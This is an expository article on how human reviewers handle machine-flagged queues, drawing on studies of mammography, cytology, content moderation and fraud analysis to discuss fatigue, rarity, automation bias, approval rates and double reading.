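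Some evidence supports the second possibility. The first three cases in a batch produced almost twice as many detected cancers as cases after the 66th, and radiologists found cancer in nearly 5% of the cases they read singly. Backmann and colleagues suspected that radiographers or first readers had alerted colleagues to worrying cases, which were then read first. They left the first three positions out of their model, but some of the effect may have remained. So avoiding 1,100 false positives meant missing somewhere between six and 30 cancers, or roughly 37 to 180 false positives avoided per missed cancer. Since a false positive at this stage may lead only to a discussion at the consensus meeting, the trade-off looks poor at 37 false positives per cancer and arguable at 180.

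Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries became more reluctant to flag cases, and that detection fell more in Norway because readers there started from a different decision threshold. The raw rates do not obviously support this. Norwegian radiologists gave a positive score to nearly 6% of women early in a batch, a larger share than English readers wanted to recall. But the populations differ. Norway screens women every two years and England every three, so English tumours have had longer to grow and may be easier to see. English readers also spent longer on each case. Backmann and colleagues estimated that faster reading accounted for 17% of the fall in detected cancers.

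The two results may also be closer than they look. In the English model, the odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 for every five further women. Over 200 women that compounds to a fall of about 8%, with a margin of error from a fall of about 21% to a rise of 3%. In Backmann and colleagues' Norwegian model, detected cancers fell by about 10% between the 10th and 200th cases. The English data therefore rule out a collapse in detection, but not a decline as large as Norway's.

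The Norwegian study left out interval cancers, so its figures do not include any cancer that both radiologists overlooked.

### How rarity raises the threshold

Reviewers also become more reluctant to flag cases when true cases are rare. In a laboratory search task described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports the same prevalence effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

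Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested in a working hospital whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms with invented names into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. Half showed cancer, but they were added so slowly that cancers made up only about 1% of the cases the radiologists saw. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one laboratory session. The practice had missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, while the six missed an average of 12% in the laboratory. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, so those tumours were clearly detectable.

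The two settings differed in more than rarity. In the laboratory the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful there, which would work against the result. False positives fell from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic, a difference that could be chance. If only the decision threshold had moved, they should have fallen to about 10%. On these figures d′ was also lower in the clinic, about 1.4 against 1.8, so factors besides reluctance, such as interruptions or less time per case, may have contributed. The estimate is rough because the test included only 50 healthy women.

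Some reluctance is reasonable. If a miss is *k* times as harmful as a needless action and the base rate is *b*, the earlier rule for when to act requires evidence at least (1 − *b*)/(*kb*) times as likely to come from a true case as from a harmless one. When half the cases are true and both errors are equally harmful, any evidence that favours a true case is enough. When 1% are true and the errors are still equally harmful, the evidence must be at least 99 times as likely to come from a true case. If a miss is also 99 times as harmful, the requirement drops back to one. Evans and colleagues note that doubting you saw a flying saucer is usually wise. Doubt becomes a fault when people allow for a disease's rarity but give too little weight to the harm of missing it.

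In a machine-flagged queue, the share of true cases that reviewers see is the precision of the flags, not the base rate in the population. In the worked example, raising the threshold lifted that precision from 18% to 42%. The software's threshold therefore affects reviewers' judgement as well as their workload, and a manager who lowers it to catch more true cases should expect reviewers to dismiss a larger share of the true cases they see. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019) made a related prediction in *Fatigue in radiology*. If software removed the obviously healthy mammograms, the rest would be harder and more tiring to read, but cancers would be more common among them and readers might miss fewer.

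Managers can also change what reviewers experience without altering the queue. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) first reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51% of those images. A majority vote of seven students did slightly worse, because a vote helps only when each voter is right more than half the time.

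Epping and colleagues then ran a trial on DiagnosUs, a platform where members of the public label medical images and get feedback on some with known answers. Throughout the trial, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. When the researchers raised the share of feedback images showing cancerous cells from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms. Asking people for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped.

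These volunteers were not specialists, and cancerous cells appeared in one in five images, which is still a high rate for screening. But feedback on known cases is easy to adjust, and many moderation and labelling teams already use it.

### Long shifts

Two hours of reading mammograms may be too short for fatigue to show. Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy*, studied whole shifts at a company whose radiologists read scans remotely for hospitals. Across 2,922,377 examinations, later checks found 4,294 major discrepancies, or 0.15%. These discrepancies occurred on average nine hours into the shift and peaked between the 10th and 12th hours. Shifts with a major discrepancy averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts.

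The figures on volume are weaker evidence of fatigue than they seem. A shift with more examinations is more likely to include an error even if the radiologist is equally careful throughout. If every examination carried the same small risk, the average volume of the shifts with errors would be the mean for all shifts plus the variance divided by that mean. With a mean of 67.6 and a standard deviation of 60.2, that comes to about 121, almost exactly what Hanna and colleagues observed. The late peak is better evidence of fatigue, if radiologists did not read an unusually large share of their cases in those hours.

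Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, avoided the problem by calculating errors per examination. At one US academic hospital, neuroradiologists made 1.34 known errors per 1,000 scans on shifts of up to 19 scans, 1.88 on shifts of 20 to 28, and 2.6 on shifts of more than 28. The team recommended a limit of 19 to 26 scans per shift. But they chose the cut-off points that separated their data most sharply, which tends to exaggerate the differences, and they did not adjust for the length of the shift or the difficulty of the scans. They also note that their quality checks caught only a fraction of the errors.

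Controlled tests point more clearly to a loss of ability. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe one in which 40 radiologists and trainees looked for bone fractures in the morning and again after a day's work. The researchers measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader finds a randomly chosen abnormal case more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. It fell from 0.885 to 0.852. In another test, 12 radiologists scored 0.926 by day and 0.806 after a night shift. A more cautious decision threshold could not explain either fall, because the measure does not depend on the threshold.

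Evidence on night work in hospitals is mixed, partly because workload also changes at night. One study cited in *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* found major discrepancies in 0.23% of MRI and CT angiography scans read overnight and 0.15% of those read by day, but for ordinary X-rays, ultrasound and CT the rates were 0.14% and 0.13%. The hospital in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* corrected emergency reports no more often at night than by day. Its night staff wrote about 20 reports an hour and its day staff 26, and the hospital required 24 hours of rest before a night shift and 48 hours after it.

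### Legal limits on reading slides

In US cervical screening, the law limits how fast a person may work. A cytotechnologist examines cells from a Pap smear under a microscope and decides whether any look abnormal. In November 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported on "Pap mills" that gave screeners an incentive to rush. According to Paxton (2010), *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, some laboratories paid staff by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments in 1988, and a daily maximum number of slides became a central part of the rules.

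Under the federal regulation *Standard: Cytology*, nobody may examine more than 100 slides in any 24 hours, counting work at every laboratory that employs them, and they must spread those slides over at least eight hours. That works out at an average of 4.8 minutes a slide, so someone who screens for four hours may read 50. The maximum "must not be employed as an individual's performance target". Each laboratory's technical supervisor must also set a personal limit for every screener and reassess it at least every six months, using rechecks of the screener's work, including 10% of the cases they passed as negative.

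An inspector told Paxton that supervisors set the limit at the maximum of 100 for between 95% and 99% of cytotechnologists. He said he had never known a laboratory to notice its own breaches, and that he found them himself with a calculator. Ann Moriarty, who chaired a professional committee on the subject, said that officials had "decided upon" the original numbers without scientific backing, and that studies had since shown screeners missing more disease as their volume rose. She argued that a regulator should first choose an acceptable sensitivity and then set the limit that achieves it. She still credited workload limits with much of the improvement in quality since 1988.

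Software made it harder to count a screener's workload. In 2003 the Food and Drug Administration approved a device that selects the parts of a slide for a person to examine, and it allowed up to 200 slides a day with that device. A competitor's device later got a limit of 170. Laboratories disagreed about how to count a slide that the screener then examined in full. In 2010 regulators decided that a slide counts as half if the screener looks only at the selected areas, and as one and a half if a full examination follows. If one slide in five needs a full examination, the average slide counts as 0.7, so a screener with a limit of 100 can read about 143.

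This counting rule reflects the time involved, but it gives screeners a reason to pass doubtful slides, because a slide that looks suspicious uses three times as much of the day's allowance as one they clear. Moriarty had heard rumours of owners telling staff to finish 200 machine-assisted slides before going home, although she knew of no laboratory that did so.

New York has long had a stricter limit than the federal one but is considering dropping it. The state currently allows 80 gynaecological slides a day, or 100 if the total includes other kinds, and a laboratory director may approve up to 96 for an experienced and accurate screener. In August 2026 the New York State Department of Health, in its *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2026), proposed raising the limit to 100 and removing the 96-slide exception, which would no longer be needed. The department took comments until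 4 September, according to the Wadsworth Center's *Laboratory Standards* page.

A 2024 bill in the New York Assembly proposed removing the 80-slide default from state law, and the version of the statute that the New York State Senate (2024) published that December no longer contains it. State limits now only have to be at least as strict as federal ones.

### Moderators' daily volume

Content moderation has no equivalent of the 100-slide limit in US federal law. Platform moderators review 600 to 800 items a day, according to an earlier report by Barrett cited in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026). Over an eight-hour shift, this is 75 to 100 items an hour, or 36 to 48 seconds each. The 2026 study assumed a rate of 800 a day to estimate how many moderators it would take to review hate speech on Twitter, now X, on the grounds that short texts are quicker to judge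 than images or video. It did not test how accurate moderators are at that pace.

A moderator and a mammogram reader therefore spend about the same time on a typical case, but that doesn't make the English results a good guide to moderation. The readers were specialists who had to read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year to stay qualified. They could spend longer on a difficult image and take a break when they wanted. In a study of 22 airport baggage screeners, detection held up over time when images came at a low or moderate rate and declined when the rate was high. A moderator with 800 posts to finish is probably closer to the screeners working at the high rate.

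The time a case needs also varies widely around the average. A one-line insult may take five seconds to read, but the Pakistani parliamentary speech ran for ten minutes. At 100 items an hour, a moderator who watched the whole speech would have fallen about 16 items behind.

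## What the machine's suggestion does to the reviewer

The mammogram readers in the previous section had no software to advise them. Reviewers working through a flagged queue know that software picked out every case, and many also see a score, a highlighted passage or a recommended decision. A reviewer who accepts such a suggestion when other evidence contradicts it shows automation bias. Researchers call the opposite mistake, rejecting a correct suggestion, algorithm aversion.

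Reviewers who see the software's verdict before forming a view are more likely both to accept its mistakes and to reject its correct answers. They may study the spot it marked on an image and skim the rest, or see little point in a long search when it marks nothing. A reviewer who has just watched the software make several silly mistakes may dismiss its next flag without good reason. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians seldom abandoned a correct diagnosis because the AI was wrong, but some did, particularly when they saw its answer early. Others ignored correct answers. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians using one reasoning model trusted 67 wrong outputs and distrusted 37 correct ones.

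Working from a flagged queue can also lead reviewers to count the same evidence twice. In the worked example, a flag multiplies the odds that a case is true by 45 (the 90% sensitivity divided by the 2% error rate on harmless cases), which raises the probability from 0.5% to 18%. That 18% already accounts for the flag, so a reviewer who starts there and counts the flag again as a reason to approve will arrive at about 91%.

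### Wrong suggestions in mammography

The best-known experiment on this is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions from a purported AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

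When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%. Over all 40 cases, the least experienced group would have averaged about 25 correct ratings. Copying every suggestion would have produced 28, and the most experienced group did only slightly better.

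One limit of the experiment is that the suggestions did not come from a real AI system. The researchers also compared cases with right and wrong suggestions, not the same cases with and without advice, so the 60-point gap includes any help the right suggestions gave. A diagnostic aid that was wrong 30% of the time would also probably not stay in use for long. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) classes simulated reading experiments as a signal that needs further testing, and contrasts them with a Swedish trial in which real AI support raised the number of cancers found.

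A lower error rate seems to make a difference. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists read lung tissue with and without a model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%), and pathologists did worse by adopting its mistake in only 12, so at most about one in ten of its wrong suggestions misled a pathologist.

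This may not hold for every accurate system. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua presents a formal model in which people have less reason to make an effort as the AI improves, so a better AI can lead to worse joint decisions than a weaker one. Rare errors do less harm in total, but a reviewer who hasn't seen one for weeks may be less ready for the next.

An error rate of 30% is not high for a flagged queue. If 18% of flags are true, the software is wrong about 82% of the cases it sends. Reviewers would soon learn that most flags are false, and the more likely danger is then that they dismiss the true ones because those are rare. Automation bias should be more of a problem where the threshold is high and most flags are correct.

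### Missed cases and false alarms

Radiologists seem to handle an AI tool's false alarms better than its misses. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers judged 60 cases, first alone and six weeks later with a commercial AI tool, while cameras tracked their eyes. On the 14 cancers that the tool had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. They also fixed their gaze on those images slightly less often and for slightly less time.

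On the 14 healthy cases that the tool wrongly marked, readers' specificity rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it. The tool marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100, so many marks carried low scores, and a low score may have reassured readers about an area that had worried them. On one healthy mammogram with marks scored at 35% and 10%, six of the ten readers saw a suspicious area without the tool and two did with it.

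*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) also found that reviewers cleared more cases when they used AI. Three Swedish radiologists read the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer, and discussed any case that one of them had flagged. Six weeks later they did the same with a commercial AI system. Mean reading time fell from 21 seconds to 13, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, and specificity rose from 67% to 86%.

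On its own, the system was much less likely than the radiologists to flag a case as suspicious. Its sensitivity was 69% and its specificity 96%, because its makers and users had tuned it for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. After seeing its output, the radiologists also flagged fewer cases. Across the two reading positions, they changed 168 readings from suspicious to clear, including 57 of women with cancer, and only six from clear to suspicious.

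The AI raised the reviewers' decision threshold and improved their ability to tell cancers from healthy cases. Their figures imply that d′, a measure of that ability, rose from about 1.3 to 1.8. With the AI, they recalled 71 fewer healthy women but missed 23 more cancers. That trade-off would differ in real screening, where radiologists already clear nearly all healthy women and have far fewer false alarms to avoid. The AI session always came second, so practice may explain part of the time saved.

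In the third study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, in 20 brain scans. Half of the scans contained at least one false finding by the AI, and readers had to look at its marks before the original images. The three least experienced readers had rated 19 of 30 wrongly marked spots as certainly normal when working alone, but rated only seven that way with the AI. They also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans with the AI, up from nine without it.

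Among the moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, which could be chance, and among the most experienced it stayed at 19. With only three readers in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on the middle group. The AI also raised the beginners' sensitivity from 69% to 100%, and readers at every level worked faster with it.

Some of the bias came from legal and professional pressure and had little to do with perception. Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it, and another said that referring doctors expect a radiologist to justify disagreeing with the AI. A reviewer under such pressure may approve a suggestion despite seeing that it is wrong.

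Reviewers working through a flagged queue never see the cases that the software failed to flag, so the large drop in sensitivity on missed cancers applies to them only within a case, for instance when the software highlights one sentence in a long post and the threat is in another. The findings on false alarms are closer to their work, and suggest that experienced staff can resist many false alarms.

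### Moderators and fraud analysts

Few researchers have tested professional moderators. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, recruited 25 from Snapchat and gave each 2,400 posts. A third of the posts came with no explanation, a third with the policy rule they supposedly broke, and a third with the target and the abusive words highlighted and labelled. The researchers planted errors. One post in ten broke no rule, and another in ten broke a rule but came with the wrong explanation.

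The explanations did not significantly change the moderators' accuracy, even on the posts with planted errors. Highlighting made them 1.34 seconds (7.4%) faster per post, while the quoted rules made no difference to speed. In a survey afterwards, 80% of moderators said they looked at the rules only when in doubt.

This is encouraging, but the accuracy figures are a rough measure. The answers counted as correct came from crowd workers, and professional moderators may have good reason to disagree with them. Also, 90% of the posts broke the rules, so a moderator who confirmed every post as a violation would have scored 90%. Without explanations, the moderators scored between 73% and 92%.

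Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Power Echoes*, studied a harder kind of moderation, in which 50 people judged disputes between customers and merchants on the Chinese review site Dianping. Those without advice tended to side with the merchant, the more powerful party, when the merchant cited rules or made threats. Others received suggestions that were labelled as AI but came from the work of human moderators. These suggestions reduced most of the biases, strengthened one and introduced another. They were deliberately good, so the experiment did not test how people would handle bad advice.

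*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports the most realistic experiment with fraud analysts. The participants were three professionals who review payments for a large online retailer. The retailer's software automatically approves low-risk payments and declines high-risk ones, and it sends analysts the rest, about 15% of which are fraudulent. The analysts could approve a payment, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague.

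When the analysts could see the model's risk score, their average time per payment fell from 79 seconds to 51 and the share they escalated fell from 5.9% to 2.2%. They wrongly declined fewer legitimate payments, 12.0% instead of 18.7%, and caught the same share of fraud, about 49%. The money lost to wrong decisions hardly changed.

Most of the time saved may have come from escalating fewer payments. Amarasinghe and colleagues added ten minutes for each escalated payment, and if the reported averages include that time, as the paper implies, fewer escalations account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per payment. The analysts themselves would have spent only about six seconds less on each one. The score seems to have made them more willing to settle doubtful cases alone, which saves money if they are right. They also reviewed payments without scores first, so some of the improvement could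 be due to practice.

### What an approval rate can show

Managers who worry that reviewers are approving cases without properly checking them often look at the approval rate, the share of the machine's flags that reviewers confirm. That rate can be strong evidence if someone knows how many of the flags are correct, but otherwise it shows almost nothing.

If a share *p* of the flags is true and a reviewer approves a share *a*, then at least |*a* − *p*| of the reviewer's decisions are wrong. In the worked example 18% of flags are true, so a reviewer who approves 95% of all flags gets at least 77% of the decisions wrong. Even if that reviewer approved all 4,500 true flags, they would also have approved 18,680 of the 19,900 false ones, which nobody who was really examining the cases would do.

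The bound can show that a reviewer made errors, but it can't rule them out. If the approval rate equals the share of true flags, the minimum error is zero, which is consistent with either perfect judgement or guessing. The table compares three reviewers of the same 24,400 flags.

| Reviewer | Approval rate | True flags approved | False flags approved | Decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
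| Approves nearly everything | 95% | At most 4,500 | At least 18,680 | At most 23% |
| Approves 18% at random | 18% | About 830 | About 3,670 | 70% |
| Approves 90% of true flags and 10% of false ones | 25% | 4,050 | 1,990 | 90% |

The guessing reviewer's approval rate looks exactly right, while the careful reviewer seems to approve too much. The fraud analysts' decline rate was similarly misleading. When they could see the score, they declined 17% of payments, close to the 15% that were fraudulent. But only 42% of the payments they declined were fraudulent, and they let through half of the fraud in the queue.

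Without knowing what share of flags are correct, we can't tell whether a 95% approval rate comes from an excellent machine with attentive reviewers or a poor machine with inattentive ones. A bank's efforts to catch money mules, people who pass on stolen money through their own accounts, illustrate the difficulty. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports that the bank replaced its old rules with a detection model that also attaches a written explanation of why each customer looks suspicious. In the first month, three analysts received 302 alerts instead of 211, and the yield (the share of alerts that proved worthwhile) rose from 61% to over 89%.

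The new model may be much better. But if the analysts' own verdicts determine the yield, persuasive written accounts would also raise it, and the analysts said that the accounts had reduced the mental effort of sorting alerts. The bank changed the model and the presentation together, so the figures cannot show how much each contributed. The bank could find out by showing analysts some of the new alerts without the written accounts.

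A manager can learn from changes and differences in approval rates even when the share of true flags is unknown. In the worked example, raising the software's threshold lifts that share from 18% to 42%, so the approval rate should rise sharply too. If it stays at 95%, or at 20%, the reviewers are probably not responding to the cases. If two reviewers draw cases at random from the same queue, and one approves 95% and the other 40%, their error rates must add up to at least 55%, although the manager can't tell from the approval rates which of them is making the mistakes.

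A high override rate is no safer as a target. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), a field experiment on loan applications, found that evaluators and an algorithm together made better decisions than either alone. But Lu told ASU News, in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), that too much disagreement made decisions worse. The algorithm was already accurate, and the gain came from a small number of cases where people corrected it, so a manager who demanded more overrides would have lost some of that gain.

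In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose judging human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They warn that a badly designed review creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

### Hiding the verdict or delaying it

Dratsch suggested remedies in an article by RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America. Designers could show the probability of each output, teach users how the system reasons, and make users feel accountable for their decisions. Later evidence counts against the first two. Sánchez reports that physicians trained in AI literacy still followed wrong advice. In an experiment at Google DeepMind, adding a confidence figure to a verdict made people rely on the verdict too much.

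In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to check facts in AI-written text. The workers judged the 280 sentences on which an AI checker had low confidence, and the checker handled the rest. On those 280, the checker was right about 60% of the time and unaided workers 69%. Nine groups of workers each saw a different selection of the checker's output, such as its search results, chosen quotations, reasoning, verdict or confidence.

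Workers who saw the quotations and search results but not the AI's verdict were right 73% of the time, the only significant improvement over unaided workers. When the hidden verdict was correct, they scored 79%, compared with 71% for unaided workers, and when it was wrong they did no worse. Workers who also saw the reasoning and the verdict scored 86% when the AI was right but did significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

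In a later round, after the workers had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence together now lowered their accuracy. The workers were members of the public, and professional reviewers might reach that point sooner, so a team that adopts such a display would need to retest it periodically.

Even when they can't see the score, reviewers of a flagged queue know that the software found each case suspicious. A manager can conceal that only by mixing in cases that the software did not flag. This would take time, but a team that does below-threshold testing already has a supply of such cases and could put them in the ordinary queue without a label.

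A reviewer can instead give a first opinion before seeing the machine's verdict. This prevents the verdict from steering the initial search, and Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which this order reduced over-reliance. People can still change a correct answer once they see the verdict. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 94 radiographers and students judged X-rays of arms and hands before they saw the AI's heatmap and then its diagnosis. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback improved accuracy overall, but not when the AI was wrong, nor for students looking at abnormal images. Everyone gave a first opinion, so the study cannot show how much worse they would have done without one.

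A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, compared having the AI give the first opinion with having it give the second. Doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources in both cases. The summary mentions no clear advantage for either order.

The main drawback of asking reviewers for a first opinion is that it takes time. Much of the appeal of a machine's suggestion is that people work faster with it, and a reviewer who must reach a full judgement before seeing it loses most of that gain. A team could ask for first opinions on a random share of cases and compare them with the reviewers' final decisions to measure how often the machine changes people's minds.

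### Explanations

Amarasinghe and colleagues found that explanations did not improve the fraud analysts' decisions, although they should help people catch mistakes, since a bad reason is easier to spot than a bad score. The explanations listed the six features that had most influenced each score, and none of the three common methods used to produce them helped. The lists slowed the analysts to between 58 and 67 seconds a payment, and lists of randomly chosen features did about as well as the real ones. Analysts still felt more confident with the genuine lists. With one method, they were certain of 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% when they saw only the score.

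Explanations can also make people more likely to follow an AI's advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants followed an AI's prediction more often when it came with a neutrally worded explanation. Jabbour and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, found that biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not remove the effect.

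Reviewers are especially likely to accept a machine's answer when it comes with a source that seems to support it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 71% to 83% with a language model's help. When the model's answer came with a citation that supported it, physicians who had been wrong adopted a correct answer 77% of the time instead of 34%. But physicians who had been right kept their answer when the model suggested a wrong one only 35% of the time, down from 92%.

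Those four numbers give a break-even point for cases in which the physician and the model disagree and one of them is right. A supporting citation adds 43 points when the model is right and subtracts 57 when it is wrong, so it helps overall only if the model is right in more than 57% of these disagreements. This threshold is approximate because the participants judged whether a source supported the answer, and those already persuaded may have judged generously.

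The loan experiment is the main result in favour of explanations. When evaluators could see which factors had driven the algorithm's recommendation, they made better choices about when to override it, though they did not override it much more often. Many of their useful overrides came when the factors contradicted each other. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more who would default.

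The loan evaluators could check whether the explanation was consistent with itself and with an application they understood. The fraud analysts could check little in a list of influential features, and they told Amarasinghe and colleagues that they wanted to know whether the highlighted features were accurate and fitted past decisions. People also add more when they know something the model does not. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found that loan officers at a small-business lender contributed more to profits when they gathered more "soft" information, meaning knowledge about a borrower that does not appear in the data.

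### Written reasons and planted errors

Many organisations make reviewers write down a reason when they override the machine. There seems to be little direct evidence on what this does, but it gives reviewers an incentive to approve. If approving takes one click and overriding takes a paragraph, a reviewer with 800 cases a day will approve the doubtful ones. The cervical screening rule that counts a fully examined slide as one and a half has the same flaw. Requiring a short reason for both decisions would remove the difference in effort but add some time to every case.

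Accountability, Dratsch's third suggestion, can go wrong in the same way. The radiologists who followed up findings they doubted sided with the AI because they were very conscious of being accountable. Accountability should reduce automation bias only if a reviewer has as much to fear from a wrong approval as from a wrong override.

A well-written reason does not prove that the reviewer thought hard about the decision. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), the reviewer was an AI agent that could depart from a fraud model's verdict and explain why. Its coherent explanations inspired more confidence than its judgement deserved. Human reviewers may write better reasons, but if the software supplies a narrative with each alert, they can paste that narrative in as their reason.

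Managers can test attention more directly by planting wrong suggestions in the queue and seeing who catches them. The Snapchat experiment did this with its false labels, and some of the moderators noticed and complained. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert by getting them used to seeing the machine make mistakes. Dratsch and Kim and their colleagues instead began their experiments by showing readers only correct AI output to build their trust. But too many planted errors could teach reviewers to distrust a good system. Participants' trust fell during Rainey's study, in which the AI was often wrong.

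Planted cases also make the approval rate informative. Suppose a manager adds some known true flags and some known false ones, and a reviewer approves 90% of the former and 10% of the latter. If the same reviewer approves 25% of the ordinary queue, the share of true flags in it is

(25% − 10%) / (90% − 10%) ≈ 19%

which is close to the 18% in the worked example. The calculation works only if the planted cases are as hard as the real ones and reviewers cannot recognise them. A reviewer who approves true and false cases equally often makes the bottom of the fraction zero, and then the approval rate contains no information about the queue at all.

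## Second readers, and machines that replace one

Planted cases can show how often a reviewer is wrong, but they don't correct the reviewer's mistakes on real cases. A second person who judges the same cases can catch some of those mistakes. Many European breast screening programmes have two specialists read every woman's mammograms. In parts of Sweden, software has begun to do some of the second reader's work. On Facebook and Instagram, where each case has only one reader, software has taken over much of that reader's work.

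### Two readers and an arbitrator

In England, a woman gets a clear result if neither reader marks her for recall, and usually goes for further tests if both do. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) covered 46 centres, of which 13 sent disagreements to a single third reader and 33 to a group. Some arbitrators also reviewed cases that both readers wanted to recall.

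The two readers disagreed about 35 women in every 1,000, nearly as many as the 42 the centres finally recalled. Arbitrators therefore strongly influence who is tested further.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis which found that double reading detects 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is one extra cancer for about 2,270 second readings, or about 44 hours of work at the English average of 69 seconds a reading. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, so second readings are hard to staff.

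### Why the two readers' errors must differ

Suppose each of two readers misses 20% of the true cases. If their errors are independent, the second reader misses 20% of the cases that the first one missed, so both miss 20% × 20% = 4%. If the second reader instead misses half of those cases, both miss 20% × 50% = 10%. If they always miss the same cases, both miss 20% and the second reader finds no additional cases.

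The table applies this to the 24,400 monthly flags in the worked example, of which 4,500 are true. Each reviewer misses 20% of the true cases and wrongly confirms 10% of the harmless ones, and the arbitrator settles three out of four disagreements correctly. In the last column, the second reviewer repeats half of the first reviewer's errors of each type.

| | One reviewer | Two reviewers, independent errors | Two reviewers, half of errors shared |
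|---|---|---|---|
| True cases that no reviewer catches | 900 | 180 | 450 |
| Cases sent to arbitration | None | 5,020 | 2,890 |
| True cases missed in the end | 900 | 540 | 675 |
| Harmless cases confirmed in the end | 1,990 | 1,090 | 1,490 |

Even if the two reviewers' errors are independent, the team misses 12% of the true cases rather than 4%, because the arbitrator wrongly dismisses a quarter of the cases that only one reviewer caught. The team could avoid these extra misses by acting whenever either reviewer says yes, but it would then act on about 3,780 harmless cases, nearly twice as many as one reviewer working alone.

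Shared errors are also hard for a manager to notice. The reviewers in the last column disagree less often, so they look more consistent and cost less in arbitration. Tested individually, they would score the same as the reviewers in the middle column.

Having two people read every case would take about 8,970 hours a month, including arbitration, at ten minutes a case and assuming the readers' errors are independent. That would require 75 reviewers instead of 34, which explains why few teams outside medicine do it.

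### Seeing the first reader's decision

Two readers may make the same errors because a case is hard, because they had the same training, or because the second reader knows the first one's decision and defers to it, much as a reviewer defers to a machine's suggestion. Readers in England are supposed to judge independently, but in most centres the second reader could see the first decision by opening the patient's record. Software hid it in only 16 of the 46.

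In the trial, centres that hid the first decision from the second reader found about 8.8 cancers per 1,000 women, and so did the others. But the margin of error on the difference is nearly 0.4 per 1,000 in either direction, almost as large as the whole benefit of a second reader in the meta-analysis. The centres also chose their own systems and served different women. So the comparison can't rule out that seeing the first decision removes much of the benefit of a second reading.

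Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reversed the second reader's order in about half of the 37,688 batches to make the two readers' errors differ. In the others, both readers went forwards or both went backwards, so that nobody could tell from the direction which group a batch was in.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues designed the trial to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, so it needed more than a million participants. Among 1,194,147 women, readers found 5,272 cancers (0.88%) when they used opposite orders and 5,212 (0.87%) when they used the same order. The margin of error ran from 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 women to 0.4 more, which ruled out the gain of 0.5 per 1,000 that the trial was designed to detect. Recalls and disagreements also hardly changed. The result was the same in the 16 centres that hid the first reader's decision from the second.

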